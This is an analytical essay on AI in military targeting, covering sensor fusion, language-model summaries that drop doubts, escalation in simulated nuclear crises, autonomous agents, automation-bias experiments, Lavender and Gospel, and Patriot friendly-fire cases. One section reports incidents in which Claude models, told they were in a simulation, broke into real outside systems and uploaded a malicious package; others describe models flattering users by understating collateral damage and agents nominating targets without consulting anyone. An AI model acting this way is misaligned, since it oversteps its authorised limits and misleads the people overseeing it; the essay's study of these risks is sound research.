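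Copied reports are hard to avoid on platforms that accept almost any kind of data. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines satellite, radar and acoustic data with ships' identification signals and social media posts, and forty accounts can repost one video. Two sensors can also share a mistake without any copying, for example when the same tarpaulin hides the load from both cameras. The second alert then adds some evidence, but less than the full factor of 18. Davidovic supposes that older fusion systems display the most confident sensor's result, perhaps with a count of how many others agree. That count is useful only if somebody knows where each report came from.

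Ranking is the last step before alerts reach the screen. If a display has room for 20 of the 585 alerts, the sorting rule removes 565 of them before anyone looks. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system that learns to rank easily confirmed, low-value targets above more important ones because its trainers inadvertently rewarded it for doing so. An analyst could check every entry on such a list and find nothing wrong, because the more important targets are missing from it.

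The memo also describes a hypothetical system that works as intended. A target is about to move, and an analyst asks for strike options using only the aircraft and weapons already in place. The system proposes a weapon with a larger blast radius, points this out and updates its collateral damage estimate. But the analyst's request excluded the option of following the target until a smaller weapon arrives, so the system doesn't list it. Wood and colleagues note the worry that decision-support systems aggravate action bias, the tendency to act when waiting would be better. A list containing only strikes probably has that effect.

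### Invented facts and missing doubts

Language models can introduce errors even when the records they receive are accurate. The best-known error is hallucination, in which a model states something that is in none of its sources. An invented unit name looks just like a real one, but a reader can search the records and find that it isn't there.

Missing uncertainty is harder to catch. Suppose the analyst's note on the truck reads, "Possible launcher, tubes partly covered, three people in civilian clothes, look again in daylight." A model condenses this to "launcher at farm, crew of three". Each part of the summary is based on the note, so someone checking it quickly would approve it. But the summary presents a possible launcher as a fact, calls the three people a crew, and omits the recommendation to look again. Staff officers also shorten notes badly, but one model can do it to every report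 in a command.

Models also tend to give answers that agree with the person asking. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a system might understate collateral damage when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. An officer who types "confirm this is a launcher" may get a more reassuring answer than one who asks what else the object could be. Asking the system to explain itself doesn't help much either. MetaConstellation lets users request clarification in plain English, but an answer that draws on the same fused record can't independently confirm the first one.

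Probasco and colleagues see nothing inherently wrong with using language models in decision support, but they worry about systems that are used for too many kinds of task. They describe early demonstrations of an all-purpose "battle buddy" that could identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, propose courses of action and send commands to an unmanned vehicle. Conversing with such a system encourages people to treat it as a companion and to use it for tasks on which nobody has tested it. Models have become far more capable since 2024, which probably makes people more tempted to do this.

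At the same error rate, faster targeting produces more errors each day. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that language models had made targeting five times as fast, enough to identify and hit 5,000 targets a day. At that pace, if one target summary in a hundred left out an important doubt, 50 targets a day would be affected.

### What models recommend in simulated crises

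Officers can also ask a language model what to do next, and researchers have tested the answers in wargames. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 games against one another, with a total of 329 turns. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attack was rare, but no model accommodated its opponent or withdrew, even when losing, and at most a model reduced the level of violence. Citing research on simulated nuclear crises, Rosen and Anderson-Samways stress that the bias towards escalation was pronounced when time was short.

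The choice of model also affects the recommendation. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The models differed noticeably in how readily they recommended escalation, and they often advised more forceful action for the United States and Britain than for China and Russia. A military that replaces one language model with another, as the Pentagon did in 2026, may therefore unintentionally change the advice its officers get.

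Earlier work found similar tendencies in older models. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in simulations with eight invented nations. All five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, even when the simulation began without a conflict.

These results are hard to judge without knowing what people would have done, and Payne's games had no human players. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario affected them significantly. Instructing a model to simulate pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The study is weaker evidence of danger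 than a 95% rate of nuclear use, but better evidence of a difference between models and people, because both faced the same crisis.

These games are more relevant to campaign plans and courses of action, where an officer might ask whether to hit the next ten sites tonight or wait. None of them tested whether a model can tell a launcher from a load of pipe. In an interview carried by Texas Public Radio (2026), Manson said that some people in the Pentagon were adding instructions for the model to check whether its answer would escalate. Manson had heard that this works rather well, but thought it needed continual testing. One weakness of this self-check is that the model that produced the bad advice is also the one checking it.

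### Agents that choose what to look for

So far, a person or a fixed program has decided which data to collect. An agent makes some of those choices instead. It is a language model that plans, uses tools such as databases or sensor controls, examines the results and repeats these steps until it treats the task as complete.

Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues that it is unjustifiable to use such agents for data fusion or battle management where lives are at stake. The argument starts with four features that make the agents useful: they take the initiative, interpret loosely worded orders and messy data, split a goal into smaller goals, and keep a memory that changes how they handle the next case.

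Suppose an officer types "find the launchers in this sector" and the agent sends a drone back to the farm. The agent's memory holds a case in which tree shade changed a vehicle's colour, so it accepts a lower score from the video than usual and gives more weight to the radar. It then nominates the truck as a target without asking anyone. The officer made none of these choices. A written rule about when to consult a person might not have helped because the language model would be interpreting the rule, as Davidovic points out.

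Some people want human judgment in strike decisions for safety, others so that somebody is responsible, and others for the dignity of those who might die. Davidovic argues that for any of these purposes, the judgment has to be a real part of the explanation of what happened. A force's choice of target usually depends on which data someone gathered, trusted and discarded. If an AI agent did all that, a person's approval at the end explains very little of the choice.

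Davidovic supports this with the analogy of a police officer who truthfully tells a prosecutor that someone resembling a suspect was seen near a murder and that the suspect has the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that supports the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor files charges. Anyone who later asks why an innocent person was charged will point to the missing video rather than the prosecutor's signature.

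Davidovic accepts that the judgment people exercise when they build and test the agent counts for something, but argues that new sub-goals and changing memory can take the outcome too far from anything the developers or the commander intended. Davidovic also thinks the agent does too much, too quickly, for people to monitor it as it works, so another AI system would have to do the monitoring, and people would then be judging that system's performance instead of the evidence about the target.

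The prosecutor comparison is less decisive than it looks, because commanders have always relied on evidence that someone else selected. If that alone made their judgment empty, it would have been empty before AI too. A better argument is that an analyst who leaves something out has exercised human judgment and can answer for it, while an AI agent can do neither. This is a strong argument about responsibility but a weaker one about safety, since an agent that reads every report might omit less evidence in a target's favor than a tired analyst would.

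The claim that people cannot oversee an agent also seems too broad. Nobody could follow all its choices, but people need to examine only the small share that leads to a proposed strike. If the officer can see the footage that the agent rejected, or consult a source that it did not select, the officer's judgment becomes part of the explanation again. Davidovic's own recommendations include hard limits that no language model interprets, and one such limit could block every nomination until a person has looked at raw data. That would take time, and a force that bought agents for speed might not accept the delay, but the obstacle to oversight would then be the force's choice rather than something inherent in agents.

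The strongest support for the argument comes from a point Davidovic makes only in passing. In one example, a commander tells an agent that a hostage is thought to be in one of several trucks and asks it to work out which. The agent finds that three cameras have picked up a little blue that matches the hostage's clothes. Davidovic uses this to illustrate what agents do well. But the request rests on the assumption that there is a hostage in one of the trucks, and an agent pursuing its goal will tend to search for the best match rather than for signs that the assumption is false. Similarly, an agent told to "find the launchers" may collect three more views of the tubes and never look for last month's pictures of pipe at the same farm.

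It is uncertain how much of this is already happening. Davidovic's main example is Lattice, a battle-management platform from Anduril. According to the paper, no public evidence shows that Lattice has a language-model agent at its core. But the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Days later, a Pentagon innovation unit announced a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

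### Models that discounted the evidence

Four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 provide some direct evidence of what agents do when their surroundings contradict their instructions. In these incidents, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

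Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning it departed from what the developers intended. The models saw evidence that the systems were real but discounted it and recklessly continued their tasks. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

A targeting agent could also give too much weight to what it was told at the start, such as "all civilians have left this sector". If it treated that as settled, it could explain away washing hanging outside the farmhouse, just as the Claude models explained away signs that the network was real. Armed forces also run exercises on the software they use in operations, so an agent could even be wrong about whether a target is real.

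In other respects, the cyber incidents are a weaker guide to military targeting. The cyber agents acted directly on computer networks, while a person still has to approve a decision-support agent's nomination. The cyber agents also acted on the false premise that nothing around them was real, and a model might be more careful if its input made clear that people could die. Maven no longer uses Claude, and other models may behave differently. The four incidents show that capable agents can fail in this way, but not how often an agent looking for trucks would do so.

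## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

A person who reviews a nomination can still stop any of the errors described so far. Armed forces do not normally publish how often this happens, so the evidence comes from experiments, some with military participants, and a few accounts from wars. In some experiments, people gave up correct answers because a machine gave different ones, while in others they largely ignored the machine, even when it was right.

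### How a review goes wrong

Suppose an officer has to approve or reject the nomination of the truck at the farm. The officer reads "rocket launcher" first, then looks at the picture to see whether the label fits. Long tubes under a tarpaulin fit it well enough. Psychologists use the term anchoring for the error that results when a first answer pulls later judgments towards it. The officer may then search the records for other launchers nearby, find two, and feel reassured, without looking for signs of irrigation work.

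This can happen even to a careful officer with plenty of time. It is more likely at the end of a night shift, or when a commander expects a certain number of decisions per hour and the old imagery takes five minutes to open.

Each reviewer also takes less responsibility when more people share it. The analyst who confirmed the detection expects the officer to check it, and the officer assumes that the analyst already has. If the strike goes wrong, both can blame the software. The Australian Army Research Centre describes the worry that soldiers will take less care when they can blame a machine. If two reviewers each catch half the errors independently, a quarter of the errors get through. If the second reviewer simply trusts the first, the procedure still lists two checks, but half the errors get through.

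### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, which grew partly out of work on radar operators, separates two things that a catch rate mixes together. Imagine that every nomination gives the reviewer some impression of how doubtful it is. Wrong nominations look more doubtful on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer's *sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The *threshold* is the amount of doubt at which the reviewer says no. If the impressions in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, then

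*d′* = *z*(share of wrong nominations rejected) − *z*(share of good nominations rejected),

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For 50% it is 0, and for 10% it is about −1.28.

If 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, a reviewer who rejects 50 of the wrong ones and 90 of the 900 good ones has a *d′* of 1.28. The other rows show the effect of changing either quantity.

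| Reviewer | *d′* | Good nominations rejected | Wrong ones caught | Wrong ones let through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 1.28 | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| More trusting | 1.28 | 18 | 22 | 78 |
| More suspicious | 1.28 | 270 | 78 | 22 |
| Hurried | 0.50 | 90 | 22 | 78 |

Reviewers who trust the machine and reviewers who are rushed miss the same number of errors for different reasons. Those who trust it can tell good outputs from bad as well as before, but they need more doubt before refusing one. Time pressure mainly makes reviewers worse at telling good outputs from bad, because they look at less evidence. It can also change how much doubt they need if refusing takes longer than approving. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, consider the link between time limits and automation bias so well established that they do not test it again.

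Ordering reviewers to be more careful only changes their threshold for rejecting a nomination. The starting reviewer would become the suspicious one, who catches 28 more errors but also rejects 180 more good nominations, and a force in the middle of a war may not tolerate that for long. To catch more errors without rejecting more good nominations, the reviewer needs better evidence. If the only evidence is the software's own record, *d′* may be close to zero, and a reviewer who then rejects one nomination in ten will catch about 10 of the 100 errors by chance.

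*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera as experimental support for the idea that good software worsens automation bias. Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Better software can still reduce the number of errors that get through. If the number of wrong nominations falls from 100 to 20 and the reviewer's catch rate falls from half to a quarter, 15 errors get through instead of 50. But human review then adds much less safety than its place in the procedure suggests.

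### People who gave up the right answer

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested people in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight pictures for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave its own answer, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children but did not tell them that the robot's answers were random.

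In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants changed their identification 58% of the time when the robot disagreed. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72% before the robot's opinion to 54% after it. In the second, with 423 people online, participants changed their identification in 67% of such cases, and accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. The robot's form, either a human shape or a box that displayed text, made little difference.

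Participants had more reason to defer to the robot than the results suggest. They rated their confidence at about 55 out of 100 and never learned which answers had been right. Someone who expects to be right 55% of the time should expect even an adviser with 90% accuracy to disagree with them in 46% of cases, so a robot that disagreed in half of them looked much like an accurate one. Participants also had only a fading memory to check the robot's advice against. The experiment is good evidence that people defer to advice they cannot verify. That may describe an officer with three minutes and a summary, but it does not describe one who has the original video.

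Radiologists can follow a wrong label even with the image in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

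I expect an imagery analyst checking a labelled box to behave more like a radiologist than like Holbrook's participants, so this is the more worrying result for armed forces.

A little knowledge of AI may make people more likely to follow it. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants had seven or ten seconds, received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, people with a little more tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most. Few participants were at the high end, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered the survey's questions about AI correctly.

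### What military participants did

Military participants have been harder to mislead. Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, compared with 9.0% for the other group. For trials with wrong advice only, the rates estimated from the study's statistical model are about 8% and 18%.

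The cadets also sensibly gave more weight to advisers described as extensively tested, changing their answers nearly twice as often, and it hardly mattered whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm. Training is a plausible reason, but the study cannot separate its effect from other differences between the cadets and the public. The cadets took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. They were also better at recognising the aircraft in practice rounds, although the statistical model adjusts for that.

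*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) found that AI labels had no significant effect on Australian officer cadets' decisions to shoot. In the study, 54 cadets played a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They watched 20-second clips in which a stranger appeared, and had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips carried a correct AI label, some a wrong one and some none. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for labels to matter, so they darkened and blurred it and tested 27 other cadets. The effect was still not significant, but with so few people, the second test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

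In the largest experiment, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians were likely to die. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that the team found no automation bias in this setting, but that this is a single study with clear limitations.

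In signal detection terms, that result concerns the participants' threshold for approval. They demanded more before they approved a machine's nomination, which is reassuring compared with approving nominations automatically, but it does not show that they could tell a wrong nomination from a right one. If detailed information makes people approve more strikes, that is an improvement only when the extra strikes are on valid targets.

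### Tired operators

In one study, a night without sleep did not measurably change how well operators could tell the software's correct detections from its errors. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, had 36 trained US service members search sonar images of the sea floor for threats, both when rested and after about 24 hours awake. Software circled possible targets, and some of the circles were wrong. While rested, the operators accepted 27% of the wrong circles and rejected 22% of the right ones. After a night without sleep, they accepted 23% of the wrong circles and rejected 19% of the right ones.

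The operators did get worse at judging their own work. On a scale of 1 to 5, their average confidence in their false alarms rose from 2.1 when rested to 2.5 at the end, and their confidence became a less reliable guide to whether they were right. The confidence rating helps decide what the navy sends to confirm or destroy the object, so a tired operator can pass on the same mistake with more confidence. The operators worked without a strict deadline, in sessions of up to three hours, so the study provides little evidence about tired people who also have to hurry.

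### When the machine is right and people are not

Reviewers can also reject correct outputs. In one set of the Australian clips, the stranger sometimes carried an oddly shaped camera instead of a rifle. When the footage was clear but the label was wrong, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94% for the rifle and 32% for the camera, so most cadets would have shot a person holding a camera. Correct labels did not measurably help. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake, so they lost its help in the clips where they needed it.

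Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and the public rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that such rejection was far more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is probably too high. The study counts people as following advice only if they changed their answer, so anyone who was right from the start and kept their answer would count as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues say they included only advice that contradicted the participant, but they count 516 trials, close to the total expected for AI advice of any kind (236 cadets with five easy trials each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would produce about 524). Many of the "rejections" may therefore come from cadets who agreed with the machine.

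Whether people defer to a machine also depends on the kind of question. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethical dilemmas, participants often doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong, even when they agreed with its suggestion. People may well defer to software about what is in a picture but resist its advice about whether to fire. However, a person who accepts the software's judgment that an object is a rocket launcher has already accepted most of the case for firing.

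The deadliest example is from 3 July 1988, when the US cruiser Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The US Navy's investigation supports a narrower account. Aegis recorded that the aircraft was climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter.

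The crew misread correct data. Anchoring seems to have played a part here too, although the first identification came from a person. Once someone had said "F-14", the crew interpreted later reports to fit. They had only minutes to decide, and they expected an attack. Patriot missile crews made the opposite mistake in 2003, when they relied on wrong automated classifications and shot down friendly aircraft. A rule requiring officers to trust their own judgment over the machine would have helped the Patriot crews but done harm in the first case.

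### Would the software do better alone?

A reviewer might make the results worse by rejecting good outputs and accepting bad ones. Some evidence for this comes from outside the military. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever of the two was better alone. When the human was better alone, working together improved on the human's results, but when the AI was better alone, the combination did worse than the AI.

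The same researchers updated their work to cover generative AI, using AI agents to collect results from 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone, and many of the tasks were unlike targeting.

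This argument for removing the reviewer depends on counting all errors alike, and it will become more tempting as software improves. In the example above, approving all 1,000 nominations gives 900 correct decisions. Adding the starting reviewer gives 860, because the 90 good nominations lost outnumber the 50 errors caught. The reviewer lowers overall accuracy but prevents half of the wrongful strikes. A commander can often strike a missed launcher the next day, though it may fire before then.

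### What a laboratory leaves out

None of these experiments gives an error rate that an armed force could use, partly because no lives depended on the participants' decisions. The machines also made mistakes in up to half of all trials, while an officer may see dozens of sound nominations before a bad one and grow careless. In that respect the experiments probably overestimate how well officers catch errors. In other respects the participants' task was harder, because they had only a few seconds and no outside help, while officers may have hours, colleagues, lawyers and a second sensor.

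Most participants also worked alone and were free to say no. They had no commander who wanted more targets and no standing order about how far to trust the system. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, the resulting errors come from the organisation, not from the operator's own bias.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's military has used at least two systems in Gaza that reportedly nominate targets in bulk. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures. The Conversation cites reporting that it generates targets "almost automatically" and that a former intelligence officer called it a "mass assassination factory". Lavender marks people as targets. Abraham (2024) described it in *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 article for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its sister site Local Call. The article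 draws on six Israeli intelligence officers who, according to Common Dreams, had themselves used AI to generate targets during the war.

By their account, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's population for people who resembled them, and gave each person a score from 1 to 100. The army set the score above which a person counted as a target, and lowering it produced more targets and more mistakes. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people. Another system, called Where's Daddy?, sent an alert when a marked person came home, where family members were often present.

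Abraham's sources also said that early in the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant marked by Lavender, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. A strike on a wrongly marked person could therefore kill many others as well.

The officers said the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. The figure came from a manual check of a few hundred names, after which the army gave sweeping approval to use the lists. If that rate held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 were marked wrongly, though the army did not attack everyone on the list. In an extract in Longreads (2024), one source described spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

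Reviewing 1,000 nominations at 20 seconds each takes 5 hours and 33 minutes, less than one officer's working day. If 100 of the nominations are wrong and the officer catches half, 50 wrong ones go forward. Even catching half looks generous for the check described. Confirming that a target is male can expose a woman marked by mistake, but it cannot catch a man marked because he bought a militant's old phone, however suspicious the officer is. Spending ten minutes on each nomination would take one officer about 21 eight-hour shifts, so a force that wanted targets quickly would understandably not choose it.

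The Israeli military rejects this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, and that the system in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the military says the computer's data are only advisory and people make the key decisions. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, also think it was probably incorrect that operators had only seconds to decide. They think Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept.

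The sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check the 20-second or 10% figures, but six officers gave broadly similar accounts. The explanation that Kahn and colleagues prefer is a weaker defence than it sounds, because commanders who accept a confidence level for a whole list also accept the errors that come with it, whether an officer spends 20 seconds or two minutes on each name.

This may also explain why Israeli personnel distrusted the software in *Black Box Warfare* while officers in Abraham's account approved Lavender's lists. Participants in the experiment decided for themselves, whereas the officers were reportedly allowed to adopt the lists without having to examine the intelligence behind them, so a sceptical officer could have worked through the names just as quickly as a trusting one. The military could settle much of the dispute by releasing the number of Lavender nominations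 that officers rejected, their reasons, and how long each review took.

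## What control remains when a weapon finds or follows its own target?

Once a crew launches a weapon that finds or follows its own target, the attack goes ahead unless someone stops it. Much of the control therefore has to come from limits that people set before launch.

They can fix the type of target, the area, how long the weapon stays active and how many attacks it may make. For the truck, a crew might allow one attack on a rocket launcher within two kilometres of the farm during the next ten minutes. The weapon's software then determines which object counts as a launcher, when to attack it and from what direction. If the tubes are irrigation pipe, the limits on area, time and number will not protect the driver, and the limit on target type will help only if the software can tell pipe from rockets.

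Some older weapons recognise their targets by much simpler signs. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the late 1980s, is a loitering munition, a drone that can circle until it detects a target and then crash into it. It homes in on radar signals. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes weapons of that generation as predictable because their tracking functions are simple. A crew that launches a Harpy knows fairly well what it will treat as a radar, whereas a crew that sends a camera-guided drone against "launchers" depends on a trained model, and such models have weaknesses in snow or unfamiliar terrain.

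Engineers also build some limits into the software, where a crew cannot easily change them. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a US policy paper, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a force fields a system. The US Patriot air-defence missile, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, is a good test of that claim.

### Patriot's automatic mode

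The Patriot missile system fires on its own in automatic mode, but an operator can still halt an engagement before launch or abort the missile in flight. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot from the late 1970s, explains these controls in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

The contractor adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the air is full of aircraft and misidentifying one is much easier. The mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence what the software did next. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

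In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to handle each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode. The Army came away convinced that it worked. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley warned against relying on it. The Army instead cut training and put less experienced people in the crews.

### Two friendly aircraft

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado began descending towards an air base in Kuwait. A nearby Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew's display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system sent the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence,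 as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both people on board.

Several things had gone wrong before that symbol appeared. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The battery lacked the codes for a second type of query. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery and could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning a unit working alone, not a weapon that fires by itself.

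The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was also very broad, because it covered models from around the world. The inquiry thought it should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The definition served as a limit on target type, and it was already too loose when the crew's shift began.

According to the inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide, and the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited, since its flight path was about to change. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may start from different moments. Either way, the Army had trained the crew to engage early and trust the system, so they had little reason to use the time they had.

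Commanders then told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status, which was meant to give people a second look. Later in the campaign, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters wanted only to prepare and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.

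Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker. There was no missile to find, but a US Navy F/A-18 was in the area, and the interceptor hit it and killed the pilot. Nobody had selected that aircraft. The new safeguard had made "ready" equivalent to an order to fire, and the officer either didn't know this or forgot it in the rush.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight and doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain what they had hit. Hawley's view seems right, because an operator who believes a ballistic missile is coming has every reason to let the interceptor continue. The ability to abort was therefore of little use without information that contradicted the screen.

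### What the investigators found

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. But the board also found that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, that air-defence systems did not share a common picture, and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

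The board also criticized how crews operated Patriot. The procedures were largely automatic and the operators had learned to trust the software, which would suit a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, those nine missiles flew among some 41,000 coalition sorties, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1. With about 60 Patriot units deployed, the board put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions. If there were two million, two wrongful engagements would be an error rate of one in a million. But US units made only 11 engagements, so 18% of them hit friendly aircraft. This is the same base-rate problem that affects alerts.

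Training made the problem worse. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft. The Army's own investigators criticised "rote drills", Hawley reports, and earlier tests had shown that the software misclassified objects, but operator training did not include this information. Hawley's project began after a general asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley came to think that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring, and that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

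*Machine Failing* (2024) disputes the emphasis on the Army's culture. It attributes the malfunction to a disconnect between the soldiers who used Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software, and argues that a better organisational culture could not have prevented it. Patriot's overly broad definition of a missile supports this view. But the software better explains why the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw the wrong symbol than why they had learned not to question it. Hawley also blames developers, so the two accounts partly agree.

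The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control. After the second shoot-down, the Air Force had gone further and barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. Fortunately, no more missiles came. Hawley still favours near-autonomous operation against a mass missile attack, if crews learn from hard cases when to trust the system.

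Later changes helped only partly. The Army developed software partly to correct these problems, but in a 2006 test of it, friendly-fire incidents like those in Iraq were still far too common. By 2017 crews were practising such cases and learning to question the system's classifications, but their training was not much longer than before.

In 2026, friendly fire brought down a jet in Kuwait without killing anyone, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Defense Opinion's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* attributes the incident to coalition forces fighting one battle with several unconnected air pictures. The Defense Science Board had described much the same weakness 21 years earlier, and it can cause a shoot-down with or without AI.

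### Drones that keep going without a link

Unlike a Patriot crew, which sits beside its launcher controls, a drone pilot may be many kilometres from the drone and depends on a radio signal that the enemy wants to block. In Ukraine, both sides surround valuable equipment with jamming. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from March 2025, describes portable Russian jammers that cut off drones within roughly 200 to 300 metres, as the pilot tries to steer the last stretch.

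Last-stage guidance lets a drone continue toward its target if the link to its pilot fails. The pilot flies the drone by video until the target is visible, then flips a switch to turn on the guidance. In a product from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, a red square appears around the target, one algorithm tracks the target and another flies the drone. In a similar system, the pilot can still make small corrections while the link works.

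In a December 2025 report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, The New York Times described an attack it had watched on a building in the village of Borysivka. The pilot and a colleague compared the camera picture with a digital map and agreed that they had the right building. The pilot then released the drone, a Bumblebee, which lost its signal on the way down but kept adjusting its course and exploded against an outside wall. A second drone filmed the impact. If someone had walked up to the building after the signal was lost, the crew might have seen them but could not have called off the attack.

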